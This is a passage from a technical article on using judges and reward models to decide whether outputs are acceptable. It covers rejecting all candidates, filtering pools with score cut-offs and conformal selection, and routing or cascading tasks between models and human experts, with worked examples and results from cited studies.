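Votes against both outputs are easy to collect, but their meaning depends on the instructions. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a set of more than 40,000 human comparisons, annotators could answer "neither response is valid", but only for egregious failures, so a response could be bad and still count as valid. Wang and colleagues then removed every comparison that received even one such vote, so a reward model trained on the data never learns from cases where an annotator rejected both responses.

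Chatbot Arena keeps its "both are bad" votes, but the standard voters apply can change over time. AI Engineer's *What Do Models Still Suck At?* (2026) reports an analysis by Peter Gostev of Arena, the company behind the site. Among the 25 strongest models, the share of these votes fell from 17–20% before reasoning models appeared to about 9% in the latest period. This fall is compatible with the rise that Chen and colleagues found for unchanged models if models improved faster than voters became harder to please. Neither trend alone measures quality against a fixed standard, especially since people's requests have also changed.

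Developers can also make "none" one of the candidates. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), some questions came with documents that could not support an answer. For these questions, the training data always ranked a response that declined to answer above one that tried. A judge that learns this can choose "none" in an ordinary comparison if one of the candidates declines. But it learns only one requirement, that the documents support an answer, and an answer can meet it and still be unusable.

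| Anchor | Main cost | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Option to reject all | collecting new comparisons with the extra option | annotators have different standards, or developers rebalance the data |
| Reference output | one reference at the bar for each task, or a shared set with known quality | the reference is above or below the bar |
| A few absolute labels | careful labelling across the range of quality | wrong labels shift the scale |
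| Votes against both outputs | one extra button | the standard is very low or changes over time |
| A candidate that declines | generating such a candidate for each task | it covers only some reasons to reject |

### Ranking first, then checking the winner

A system can also rank the candidates and then check whether the top one is good enough. If it isn't, the system returns nothing or passes the task on. This requires one absolute judgment per task instead of one per candidate, so a developer can use a more careful check, such as a human review.

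Ranking candidates before checking them also makes a pass more trustworthy, because a higher share of the outputs that reach the check are good. In the earlier hard task, 2% of candidates are good, and the check passes 90% of good outputs and 10% of bad ones. With 16 candidates, at least one is good 28% of the time.

| How well the ranker finds a good candidate when there is one | Winners that are good | Passed winners that are good |
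|---|---|---|
| Picks at random | 2% | 16% |
| Finds one half the time | 14% | 59% |
| Always finds one | 28% | 77% |

If the winner fails and the system checks the runner-up, then the next candidate, and so on, bad outputs get more chances to pass. If all 16 candidates are bad and the check wrongly passes each one 10% of the time, with independent errors, at least one passes 81% of the time, compared with 10% if the system checks only the winner. A system that works down the list therefore needs a stricter check.

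The table assumes that bad winners pass the check no more often than other bad outputs. They probably pass more often, because the ranker chose them for looking good. In Rho and Lee's experiment, 54% of the bad winners from 32 candidates scored above zero. If the check passed half of the bad winners, the 77% in the table would fall to 41%. The problem is worst when the same model ranks and checks. A check that uses different evidence, such as running the code or opening the 3D file, is less likely to share the ranker's mistakes.

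Developers should therefore test the check on winners rather than on a random sample of candidates. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) tests calibration this way, comparing the winner's stated probability of being correct on each problem with whether it was correct.

A check can also do harm when it rejects good outputs and the system has nothing to put in their place. Iyengar looked at an AI agent that resolved 32.5% of a set of software issues with one attempt each. The figure fell to 25.1% when the system submitted only attempts that a verifier rated at least 50% likely to be correct. That measure treats a wrong fix and no fix as equally bad. If a wrong fix is worse, the check may still be worthwhile, depending on how many wrong fixes it stopped.

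## Filtering a pool of outputs from many tasks

Developers often have a judge score outputs from thousands of tasks and then keep only some of them, for example to train another model. They can keep a fixed share, such as the top 30%, or keep every output that scores above a fixed threshold.

### A fixed share or a fixed bar

A top-30% filter keeps 30% of the pool, however good the pool is. Suppose the pool has 1,000 outputs and the judge ranks them all correctly. If 600 are acceptable, the filter keeps 300 of them and discards the other 300. If only 100 are acceptable, it keeps those 100 along with 200 unacceptable ones. A filter with a fixed score cutoff would keep all 600 acceptable outputs in the first case and only the 100 acceptable ones in the second, but only if the developer knows which score separates acceptable outputs from unacceptable ones.

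A developer may tolerate some failures among the outputs that pass. Let $\mu$ be the share of the whole pool that fails and $\alpha$ the largest share of failures allowed among the accepted outputs. If $\mu$ is larger than $\alpha$, any filter has to reject at least

$$\frac{\mu-\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

of the pool, as Kotte (2026) shows in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* A perfect ranker reaches this minimum by keeping every acceptable output and then adding failures until they make up a share $\alpha$ of the total. If 40% of the pool fails and the limit is 10%, the filter must reject at least a third.

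The minimum share of answers that must be withheld can be very high. On one set of factual questions, five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters gave wrong answers about 80% of the time on average. Bringing the error rate among the remaining answers down to 10% would mean withholding at least 78% of all the answers. Even a perfect judge would have to withhold that many, but the figure would fall if the models gave better answers.

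### How well reward models order a whole pool

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski designed a test for top-fraction filters. The developer supplies a pool of outputs, a judge's scores, separate quality ratings and the number of outputs to keep. The test keeps the highest-scoring outputs and reports their average quality rating. It reports within-task accuracy separately.

Their main pool came from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses for helpfulness from 0 to 4. It had 378 tasks with four responses each, so the top 30% was 454 responses. A random selection would average 2.83, and the 454 highest-rated responses averaged 3.73. Six released reward models selected sets that averaged 3.20 to 3.33, achieving 41% to 56% of the possible improvement over random selection.

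Most of the shortfall came from how many responses the models took from each task. If someone used the ratings to choose that number for every task but kept the model's ranking within each task, the average rating would rise by 0.36 to 0.48 points. Correcting the rankings within tasks would then add about 0.04 to 0.06. These figures overstate what a real judge could gain, because only one person rated each response and the calculation treats that rating as the truth.

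Another of their pools shows how little the order within tasks can matter. It had six responses to each of 541 requests, and a program checked whether each response followed the instructions. All six passed for 218 requests, and all six failed for 54. Those 218 requests supplied 1,308 passing responses, more than the 974 that a top-30% filter keeps. A judge that could recognise those requests could therefore keep only passing responses, even if it could not rank two responses to the same request.

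### Training with and without the right averages

To test whether learning each task's level improves filtering, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained three versions of a reward model that differed only in what they learned about each task's average rating. If $e_j$ is the difference between the score and the rating of response $j$, the average squared error over a task's $n$ responses splits into two parts:

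$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_j e_j^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j (e_j-\bar e)^2 + \bar e^{\,2}.$$

The first part measures errors in the gaps between responses to the same task. The second measures the error in the task's average. The researchers trained one version on both parts. For another, they shuffled the average ratings between tasks. For the last, they dropped the second part, so training provided no evidence about the level of the ratings, as in pairwise training.

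The researchers trained the models on 5,239 tasks and tested them on 1,123 others. These results are averages over five training runs of a 1.7-billion-parameter model.

| Average rating used in training | Within-task accuracy | Average rating of the top 30% |
|---|---|---|
| The task's own | 75.3% | 3.345 |
| Another task's | 74.7% | 3.234 |
| None | 76.1% | 3.226 |

The version that was best at ranking within tasks selected the worst set. Its responses were rated 0.118 points lower than those selected by the version with the correct averages (the table's figures are rounded). The difference had the same sign in all five runs, and a smaller model showed a similar difference of 0.095. Random selection would give a rating of 2.85 and perfect selection 3.81, so learning the correct averages raised the share of the possible improvement over random selection that was achieved from 39% to 52%.

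The versions differed by only about one percentage point in within-task accuracy, so the experiment does not show that better ranking makes filtering worse. But a developer who used that accuracy to choose a version for filtering would have picked the wrong one.

### Removing each task's average

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also removed the task levels from the scores of trained reward models. For each task, they generated 12 extra responses, averaged the reward model's scores for them, and subtracted that average from every candidate's score. This cannot change the order of candidates within a task. The average rating of the selected responses fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. If the levels were arbitrary offsets, removing them should have improved the filter.

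The earlier two-task example shows how this can happen. A filter that keeps the best two of A1 (0.95), A2 (0.90), B1 (0.40) and B2 (0.20) should keep A1 and A2. Subtracting each task's average leaves 0.025 and −0.025 for task A, and 0.10 and −0.10 for task B. The filter now keeps B1 and A1, so it has replaced A2, a good output, with B1, the better of two bad ones.

The loss equals the share of responses replaced multiplied by the difference in average rating between the responses removed and their replacements. For the reward model with the largest loss, the subtraction replaced half of the selected responses. The removed responses had an average rating of 3.31 and their replacements averaged 2.65, so the loss was 0.5 × 0.66 = 0.33.

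Three of the six reward models had learned only from pairwise choices, which do not determine the levels. Their selections still averaged 3.20 to 3.27, well above the 2.83 for random selection. They could have beaten random selection just by ordering outputs correctly within each task, but removing the levels lowered their averages by 0.15 to 0.33 points. Hasanaliyev and colleagues had shown that such levels follow a pattern, and this drop shows that part of the pattern reflects quality.

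Prompted judges gave similar results, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 losing 0.10 points and Claude Haiku 5.5 losing 0.22. In the pool of checkable instructions, the share of selected responses that passed fell by 6 to 11 percentage points for the six reward models. In a pool of news summaries, quality fell for five of the six models, but by less.

The levels are more useful in some pools than in others. About 26% of the variation in HelpSteer's ratings was between tasks, so some tasks did have better responses than others. In a later dataset, HelpSteer2, almost none of the variation in people's ratings was between tasks, but 34% to 64% of the variation in the six models' scores was. In a pool like that, differences in level are weak evidence of quality, and removing them might help.

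A better selection may also make little difference to the model trained on it. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained a small model on data filtered with and without the levels, two AI judges preferred neither version of the model. The judges often contradicted themselves when the order of the answers was swapped, so this test could easily have missed a real difference.

### The same cut-off on new data

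Their test of fixed cut-offs is less reassuring than the average ratings suggest. The researchers set each reward model's cut-off to keep 30% of the responses in one half of the HelpSteer tasks. On the other half, the cut-offs kept 26% to 35%, but on HelpSteer2, five of the six kept 46% to 60%.

The average rating of the accepted responses hardly changed, from 3.17 to 3.38 on the data the researchers used to set the cut-offs and 3.19 to 3.39 on HelpSteer2, so most of the additional responses were good. But the share rated below 2 was at most 3.1% in either half of HelpSteer and 3.4% to 8.5% on HelpSteer2. A developer who looked only at the average would miss this increase. Differences in how the responses were rated may explain some of it, because the two datasets used different raters and procedures.

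### Translation metrics as filters

In machine translation, developers use automatic metrics both for filtering (discarding bad translations from training data) and for selection (choosing among several translations of one sentence). Professionals marked every error in Chinese-to-English translations from a 2023 competition, so researchers can test the two uses separately.

For filtering, a translation counted as good if it had no major errors and no more than about four minor ones. The main metrics scored 76 to 82 out of 100 on a measure that combines precision with the share of good translations kept. When the limit was one minor error, the best score was 68. For selection, each metric chose from 15 translations of the same sentence, and it picked one of the best translations 30% to 43% of the time.

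These two sets of figures are not directly comparable, because guessing would score differently on each test. The ranking of the metrics also did not reverse between the tests. GEMBA-MQM, which asks GPT-4 to list a translation's errors, came first at separating good translations from bad and second at selection. Testing a metric for both uses shows how far to trust it in each, but here it would hardly have changed which metric a developer chose.

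The best cut-off varied between languages and from year to year. For one metric, it was −5.45 on the 2022 data and −3.57 on the 2023 data. *Model-Based Quality Assessment for Massively Multilingual Parallel Data* (2026) describes a filter with a separate metric and cut-off for each translation direction. Setting a cut-off for each direction is more practical than setting one for each task, because one direction covers many sentences.

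Filtering translations is harder when most of them are good. Garland and Berger (2026), in *ROC Analysis for Evaluating Translation Quality Estimation Systems*, measured how well metrics separated translations with errors from those without. One metric had an AUC of 0.813 on a weak translation system's output and 0.721 on a strong one's. *Can Automatic Metrics Assess High-Quality Translations?* (2024) reports that metrics miss small differences in quality, especially when all the alternatives are good. A metric tested on an old system may therefore do worse on that system's successor, as the Remote Labor Index's automated judge did on newer agents.

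The strictest filter does not always produce the best training data. *AfriMTEB and AfriE5* (2025) describes a model for African languages whose developers filtered machine-translated training examples at three cut-offs.

| Cut-off | Examples kept | Average test result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | about 433,000 | 62.5 |
| 0.75 | about 60,000 | 63.2 |
| 0.80 | about 7,500 | 58.3 |

The highest cut-off removed so much that the loss of variety outweighed the gain in quality. The difference between the other two is small.

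Developers should not use the same metric to filter the data and to judge the result. *Adding Chocolate to Mint* (2025) shows that a metric is biased towards translation systems trained on data selected with that metric. By most metrics, filtered data was better than a random sample, but this bias made it hard to tell which filter was best.

### Setting a cut-off from labelled examples

The simplest way to check a filter is to label a random sample of the outputs it accepts. If 5% of all accepted outputs were failures, the chance of finding none in a sample of 59 would be

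$$0.95^{59} \approx 0.048.$$

A developer who finds no failures among 59 labeled outputs can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 5%. Showing that it is below 1% with the same confidence takes 299 labeled outputs with no failures. For the 5% limit, the sample must include at least 93 outputs if one fails and 124 if two fail. The developer must choose the sample size in advance, because adding labels until the result looks good makes it more likely that a pool with too many failures will pass by chance.

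The sample also has to be random. Labelling every candidate for a few tasks gives much weaker evidence, because candidates for the same task tend to pass or fail together. Even when the overall failure rate is low, the rate for hard tasks can be high. If 90% of accepted outputs come from easy tasks and 1% of those fail, the overall failure rate can be 5% even though 41% of the accepted outputs for hard tasks fail.

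Choosing a cut-off is riskier than checking one, because trying many cut-offs on the same labels gives luck more chances. Kotte uses a procedure that avoids this problem:

1. Label a random sample from the whole pool.
2. Start with the strictest cut-off that leaves enough labelled outputs to test, and calculate an upper limit on its failure rate at the chosen confidence.
3. If the limit is within the target, move to the next looser cut-off and repeat.
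4. Stop at the first cut-off that does not pass, and use the last one that did.

The procedure can end with a cut-off that is too loose only if it passes the first such cut-off it reaches. At 90% confidence, the chance of this is at most 10%, however many cut-offs are on the list.

The formula for the upper limit affects how much the filter can accept. With no failures in 59 labels, the exact calculation gives a limit of 5%, while Hoeffding's inequality, a simple formula that also works for graded losses, gives about 18%. Kotte tested 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target. At strict targets, a version of Hoeffding's formula gave a usable cut-off for 51 of them, and the most efficient method gave one for 80. For many of the others, no usable cut-off was possible because the models failed too often.

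*Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) describes two related methods, COIN and LEC, for deciding which answers to accept. COIN also uses upper confidence limits, while LEC uses expected errors, so it can set a less cautious cut-off.

### Conformal selection

*Conformal Alignment* (Gui, Jin and Ren, 2024) instead adjusts the cut-off to each batch of new outputs, so that the average share of failures among accepted outputs stays at or below a target $\alpha$.

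1. Collect outputs for a set of reference tasks and label each as passing or failing the bar.
2. Split them at random into a training set and a calibration set.
3. Use the training set to build a predictor of whether an output will pass.
4. Use the predictor to score the $N$ calibration outputs and the $m$ new ones.
5. For each new output $j$, count the calibration outputs that fail the bar but score at least as high as $j$. Call this count $F_j$ and calculate

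$$p_j = \frac{1+F_j}{N+1}.$$

6. Sort the new outputs from the smallest $p$ to the largest. Find the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th value is at most $\alpha k/m$, and accept the first $k$ outputs. If there is no such $k$, accept nothing.

Suppose there are 99 calibration outputs and 10 new ones, and the target is 20%. The limit for the $k$-th output is then $0.02k$.

| Place among the new outputs | Failures scoring at least as high | $p$ | Limit |
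|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 8 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 6 | 14 | 0.15 | 0.12 |

If the remaining four also exceed their limits, the method accepts five outputs. Each output's $p$ is a slightly cautious estimate of the share of all outputs that fail but score at least as high as it does. Accepting five of the 10 new outputs would therefore let through about 10 × 0.09 = 0.9 failures, or 18% of those accepted. Accepting six would let through about 1.5, or 25%.

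The guarantee is an average over many repetitions, so a particular batch can do worse. A batch with no accepted outputs counts as having no failures, so a filter that accepted nothing half the time, and had failures in 40% of its accepted outputs the other half, would still meet a 20% target. A developer who needs confidence about one batch has to label a sample from it.

The guarantee holds even if the predictor is poor, but a poor predictor makes the method accept very little. The perfect ranker described earlier had a pooled AUC of 0.505 because of its large task offsets. About half of the outputs it scored above almost any cut-off would be failures, so conformal selection with a 5% target would accept almost nothing. Each task in that example had one correct output, so a developer who first kept the ranker's top output for each task could accept all of those outputs.

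Gui and colleagues tested the method on trivia questions with two older language models. With a target failure rate of 5%, it accepted about half of the acceptable answers from LLaMA-2-13B-chat and almost none of those from the weaker OPT-13B. The method worked well with a few hundred labelled examples. They compared it with a simpler rule that, for the 5% target, accepted any answer the model itself considered at least 95% likely to be correct, and used corresponding thresholds for other targets. The simpler rule exceeded the target failure rates and accepted fewer of the acceptable answers.

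They also applied the method to AI-written reports on chest X-rays. A report passed if it matched a radiologist's report on at least 12 of 14 findings, according to an automated labeller. The guarantee covers only that standard, so a report that was wrong about two findings could still pass.

### When new tasks differ from the labelled ones

Conformal selection assumes that the new outputs and the calibration outputs are *exchangeable*, meaning that shuffling them together would not change the probability of the data. This holds if the developer draws the calibration tasks at random from the same source as the new ones. It can fail if the new tasks are harder, if a different model writes the new outputs, or if people labelled only outputs that looked suspicious.

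Kotte tested what happens when a cut-off set on one dataset is applied to another where the model fails more often than the target allows. The accepted outputs exceeded the target failure rate in 14 of 16 such cases. Adjusting the cut-off after each accepted output did not prevent this. A monitor given the correct verdict on every output, including those it withheld, certified none of the 16 cases, which was correct. Where the target was achievable, it released 65% to 97% of the outputs. However, a filter is hardly needed when every output already has a verdict.

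*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) notes that most confidence scores for generated text have no guarantee that still holds after the model, prompt or subject changes. After such a change, developers can label a new random sample of accepted outputs. If too many fail, the developers need new labels from the whole pool to set another cut-off.

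## Routing tasks between models and people

A developer with a cheap, weak model and an expensive, strong one can divide tasks between them in two ways. A *router* chooses a model based on the task, before any output exists. A *cascade* runs the weak model first, then either accepts its output or *escalates* the task to the strong model. Either design can send tasks to a person as a last resort. Routing avoids the cost of running the weak model on tasks that go to the strong one, but it relies on a prediction of how well each model would do, whereas a cascade has an actual output to evaluate.

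Both designs can aim for the better output or for an acceptable one, and the two aims send different tasks to the strong model.

### A hundred tasks

Suppose both models attempt the same 100 tasks, and people judge every output against the bar and against the other model's output.

| Which outputs meet the bar | Tasks | Tasks where people prefer the strong model's output |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 50 | 35 |
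| Only the strong model's | 20 | 20 |
| Only the weak model's | 5 | 0 |
| Neither | 25 | 18 |
| Total | 100 | 73 |

A perfect preference router always picks the model whose output people would prefer. It calls the strong model 73 times and delivers 75 acceptable outputs, one for every task that either model can do. It also delivers 25 unacceptable outputs without flagging them.

A perfect acceptance router uses the weak model on the 55 tasks where its output passes, uses the strong model on the 20 where only the strong model's output passes, and sends the other 25 to a person. It gets the same 75 acceptable outputs from the models with 20 calls to the strong model. The preference router makes 53 more of these calls, of which 35 improve an output that was already acceptable and 18 replace one unacceptable output with another.

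A perfect check of the weak model's output is not enough for a cascade to match this. The check would identify the 45 outputs that fail, but not which of those tasks the strong model can do. The cascade would therefore call the strong model on all 45 tasks. The strong model would fail on 25 of them, and the cascade would need a second check to catch those failures.

In real pools of models, too, there are many tasks where the choice of model makes no difference to acceptance. *LLM Router* (2026) describes a pool of leading models in which every model answered the same 24% of the questions correctly and every model failed on another 14%. Routing could affect correctness only on the remaining 62%.

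### What a win rate leaves out

Escalating a set of tasks changes the number of acceptable outputs by

$$N(\text{weak fails, strong passes}) - N(\text{weak passes, strong fails}).$$

Escalating all 100 tasks gains 20 acceptable outputs and loses 5, which raises the total from 55 to 70. Tasks where both outputs pass or both fail don't change the total.

The strong model's 73% win rate does not show how many tasks would go from an unacceptable output to an acceptable one if escalated. If all 200 outputs were acceptable, or all were unacceptable, the strong model could still win 73 comparisons, but escalation would gain nothing. Escalation would gain 73 tasks if, on every task the strong model wins, its output were acceptable and the weak model's were not. That is the most it could gain, provided people always prefer an acceptable output to an unacceptable one.

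Each model's pass rate narrows down how many tasks only the strong model can do, but doesn't determine the exact number. If the weak model passes 55 of 100 tasks and the strong model passes 70, there could be between 15 and 45 tasks that only the strong model can do. The number is 15 if the strong model can do everything the weak one can, and 45 if the two models never fail the same task. To find the actual number, a developer has to test both models on the same tasks.

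*Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) compared two versions of Google's Gemma 3 model, one about 12 times the size of the other, on 250 school mathematics problems. The paper's accuracy figures imply that both models solved 28.4% of the problems, only the larger solved 20.0%, only the smaller solved 8.8%, and neither solved 42.8%. The smaller model failed on 62.8% of the problems, but the larger one solved less than a third of those.

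In a small trial with questions about obscure facts, the larger model answered 28% correctly and the smaller 12%, and the smaller was never right when the larger was wrong. Passing questions from the smaller model to the larger could therefore correct 16% of the answers, but not the 72% that both models got wrong. Those questions need a system that can look up the answer.

Difficulty explains much of this pattern. Wang, White and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided*, use a standard model of test results in which a model of ability $\theta$ passes a task of difficulty $d$ with probability $\sigma(\theta-d)$. The gain from escalating is then

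$$\sigma(\theta_{\text{strong}}-d)-\sigma(\theta_{\text{weak}}-d).$$

If the stronger model has an ability of 2 and the weaker model has an ability of 0, escalation raises the chance of passing by 46 percentage points at a difficulty of 1. At a difficulty of −3 or 5, it adds only 4 points, because both models usually pass the easiest tasks and fail the hardest. In the paper's data, escalating the hardest fifth of queries produced overall accuracy 6.3 points lower than escalating the next-hardest fifth.

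### Routers that learn from preferences

An influential early router learned from votes. Ong, Almahairi and colleagues (2024), in *RouteLLM*, trained several routers on about 65,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons. Any two particular models had met too rarely to learn from, so the researchers grouped models into tiers by their Arena scores and treated the top two tiers as "strong" and the third as "weak". Each router reads a prompt $q$ and predicts the probability that a strong model's answer would win. It chooses the strong model if

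$$P(\text{strong wins} \mid q) \ge \alpha.$$

Raising $\alpha$ saves money by sending more prompts to the weak model. No value of $\alpha$ isolates the prompts on which both models would fail, because the strong model may be likely or unlikely to win the comparison on those prompts.

Ong and colleagues tested the routers with GPT-4 as the strong model and Mixtral 8x7B as the weak one. They measured the share of prompts that had to go to GPT-4 to close half of the quality gap between the two models. A lower share is better, and random routing has to send about half of the prompts to GPT-4.

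| Test | Random routing | Best router trained on votes alone | Best router with added labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT Bench (open-ended chat) | 49% | 25% | 13% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions) | 50% | 45% | 35% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 50% | 54% | 34% |

Training on votes alone worked well for chat but gave close to random results on the two tests with correct answers. For MMLU, the added labels came from about 1,500 questions with known answers, less than 2% of the training data. For the chat test and the other test with correct answers, the added labels came from about 120,000 comparisons judged by GPT-4.

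Ong and colleagues attribute the poor results to the kind of question, since few Arena prompts resemble MMLU or GSM8K. The GSM8K result supports this explanation over the idea that preferences are a poor guide to correctness, because the labels that helped there were also preferences.

*RouteJudge* (2026) describes a platform that scores routers by users' votes. A router earns 1 point if its chosen model wins, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. Users can also make an absolute judgment by voting "both bad", which gives both routers 0. The average score therefore falls when both chosen models fail. But a score of 0 can still mean either that an answer was useless or that it was good and lost to a better one.

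### Routers that learn from correctness

Many recent routers learn from records of which models answered which questions correctly. A typical one predicts each model's chance of being right on a new question and chooses the model with the highest chance, sometimes after subtracting a penalty for cost.

*The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 routing methods on five benchmarks. Even the best combinations of method and settings were 10.6 to 29.4 percentage points less accurate than an *oracle*, which always picks a model that answers correctly if there is one. The leading methods were almost tied. The best averaged 77.0% accuracy, and a simple method that looks up similar past questions reached 76.9%.

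Methods built on pairwise comparison did about as well. One based on Elo scores averaged 76.9%, and Frick and colleagues' Prompt-to-Leaderboard method averaged 76.5%. These benchmarks record whether each answer was correct, so the result shows that a comparative method can choose well between models when it has correctness data, not that people's votes can replace that data.

Most of the gap to the oracle came from questions that only a few models could answer. In one benchmark with nine models, such questions made up 14% of the total but accounted for 65% of the gap. The routers tended to choose models that were strong overall, even on questions where a weaker model was right. Ten times as much training data, larger networks and further training raised accuracy by only 1.2 points on average. Lu and colleagues suggest that routers may need to see part of an answer before choosing, which would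 make them more like cascades.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar limit in *LLMRouterBench*, using 33 models and 21 datasets. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) collects the benchmark's average results for a pool of small models.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random choice of model | 48.8% |
| Best single model | 68.0% |
| Best router | 71.9% |
| Best model for each dataset, chosen in hindsight | 73.1% |
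| Oracle | 91.6% |

The best router did slightly worse than a rule that uses only the dataset a question came from. The router may therefore have learned which models are good at mathematics or code, but little about individual questions.

A router trained on correctness can still send a question to a model without checking whether the answer is likely to be good enough. If it always picks the model with the highest predicted chance of being correct, it treats a question where two models have chances of 90% and 80% the same as one where they have chances of 10% and 5%. These benchmarks also give a router no credit for recognising that every model will fail, as all the models did on about 17% of the questions in the nine-model benchmark.

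Commercial routers have also performed poorly. Wang and colleagues tested six in 14 settings, and none was more accurate than choosing at random between Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5 at the same average cost. The worst was 10.5 points less accurate. One reason is that Gemini was only 1.6 points less accurate than Opus at 4% of the cost, so routing could gain little.

Counting correct answers per dollar can also favor queries with short answers over hard ones. Escalating the fifth of queries with the shortest answers cost 1.5% as much as escalating the hardest fifth, and accuracy was only 1.6 points lower. Wang and colleagues call this "accuracy hacking". A developer who cares more about long, difficult tasks would have to give them more weight.

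### When low confidence is reason enough to escalate

Most cascades escalate a task when the weak model's confidence is low. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, worked out when this is the right rule. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the chances that the first and second models are correct, and let $c$ be the cost of calling the second model, measured in errors. Keeping the first answer has an expected cost of $1-p_1$, and escalating has an expected cost of $1-p_2+c$. Escalating is therefore better when

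$$p_2-p_1>c.$$

A confidence rule looks only at $p_1$. Here are two tasks where it goes wrong.

| Task | First model correct ($p_1$) | Second model correct ($p_2$) | Gain from escalating |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 50% | 90% | 40 points |
| Y | 20% | 25% | 5 points |

The confidence rule escalates Y before X, but if the second call has to gain at least 10 points to be worth its cost, only X should go to the second model.

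Confidence is enough to route tasks if ranking them by $p_1$ gives the same order as ranking them by $p_1-p_2$. This is true, for example, when the second model is equally reliable on every task. The orders may not match when the second model is a specialist, when some labels are random, or when the tasks in use differ from those in training.

Jitkrittum and colleagues used image classifiers to show how routing by confidence can fail. The first classifier was a generalist, and the second had trained on all the dog pictures but only a small fraction of the others. The confidence rule sent the second classifier any picture the first was unsure about, even if it didn't show a dog. A small network that used the first classifier's output to predict the gain from escalating did better, because it learned to escalate mainly dogs. When both classifiers were generalists, the confidence rule did about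 as well as the alternatives.

Pishehvar and colleagues found the same distinction in language models. They had the smaller Gemma model answer each problem ten times, grouped the answers by meaning, and measured how much the answers varied. This variation predicted whether the smaller model was wrong with an AUC of 0.871. It was less accurate at predicting whether the smaller model was wrong and the larger one right, with an AUC of 0.734. On a second set of 150 problems, the AUCs were 0.863 and 0.648. The smaller model's answers vary just as much on problems that neither model can solve as on those that the larger one can.

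The weaker signal was still useful. Escalating the 56% of problems with the most disagreement to the larger model gave an accuracy of 52.8%, compared with 43.5% for escalating the same number at random and 48.4% for using the larger model on every problem. The cascade did better than the larger model alone because it kept some correct answers to problems that the larger model would have got wrong.

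However, if a call to the larger model costs 12 times as much as a call to the smaller one, ten answers from the smaller model cost nearly as much as one from the larger. The cascade then costs $10 + 0.56 \times 12 \approx 16.7$ units per problem, compared with 12 for always using the larger model. With five answers instead of ten, the cascade cost 11.6 units and still reached 52.0%.

Pishehvar and colleagues also warn that a signal may measure only how hard a question looks. On artificial arithmetic problems, disagreement predicted the smaller model's errors well, but so did a simple rule that counted digits and operations without calling any model.

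Other studies separate the risk of failure from the benefit of escalating. *LLMs Can Predict Failure Risk* (2026) concludes that its routers were "miscalibrated about the marginal value of escalation". In *Expected Gain-based Escalation in Vertical Federated Learning* (2026), where several organisations hold different data about the same cases, a rule based on expected gain was consistently more accurate than one based on confidence.

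The number of escalations also limits the benefit, since escalating 5% of tasks can raise accuracy by at most 5 points. *Local or Escalate?* (2026) tested a gate that controls when a spoken assistant consults a stronger model. On its external tests, the gate beat random escalation by 7.1 points at its most aggressive setting but by only 0.7 at its most conservative.

### Sending a task to a person

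When tasks can also go to a person, the absolute level of each probability matters. Suppose delivering an unacceptable output costs 100, a person's work costs 20 and is always acceptable, a strong-model call costs 1, and a weak-model call costs nothing.

| Chance that the weak and strong outputs pass | Expected cost, weak | Expected cost, strong | Cost, person | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
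| 99% and 99.5% | 1 | 1.5 | 20 | weak model |
| 30% and 90% | 70 | 11 | 20 | strong model |
| 10% and 20% | 90 | 81 | 20 | person |

People might prefer the strong model's output 75% of the time in all three rows, so a router based on preferences could treat them alike. Knowing how much escalating to the strong model raises the chance of passing isn't enough to choose a route either. In the last row, the strong model is 10 percentage points more likely to pass, which easily justifies a call that costs 1, but a person is a much better choice than either model. In practice, people's work can also fall short of the bar, which would raise the cost in the fourth column.

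*Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (Fanconi and van der Schaar, 2025) describes a cascade of a small model, a large model and a human expert. A model judges whether each answer is correct, and the system uses 100 labelled examples to turn that judgment into a calibrated probability that the answer is correct. If this probability is too low for the small model's answer, the task goes to the large model. If the system is too uncertain about its estimate at either stage, the task goes to the expert. The developers choose these cut-offs to keep a weighted sum of errors, computing costs and requests for human help low.

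Once a task reaches the large model, the system estimates the probability that the answer is correct and involves the expert only if that estimate is too uncertain. It doesn't check whether the probability is too low, so it would release an answer with a low but precisely estimated chance of being correct. A cascade that must meet an acceptance bar should also require a minimum probability of correctness at its last stage.

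Zellinger, Liu and Thomson (2025), in *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention*, found a way to avoid some of the wasted strong-model calls in the 100-task example. Each model except the last has two cut-offs:

- Above the higher one, the system returns the model's answer.
- Between the two, it escalates to the next model.
- Below the lower one, it gives up at once, and a person can take over.

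A cascade can abstain early, before passing a question to a larger model. This works because small and large models tend to fail on the same questions, so very low confidence in the small model's answer suggests that the large model will fail too. Across six benchmarks, early abstention cut costs by 13.0% and errors by 5.0% on average compared with letting only the last model abstain, but the cascades abstained 4.1% more often. The benefit varied, and on one benchmark the combined measure of errors, cost and abstentions got slightly worse. Zellinger and colleagues found that early abstention helped most when computing was expensive and abstaining carried a small penalty. Developers can use labelled examples to set the confidence cut-offs, as they would for a filter.

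### When preference is the right signal

If every model's output will be acceptable, the choice between models depends only on cost and on which output people prefer, so preference judgments are more useful than acceptance judgments. This is often the case in casual conversation, where most answers from a good model are usable but people still like some better than others. RouteLLM's routers did best on this kind of task.

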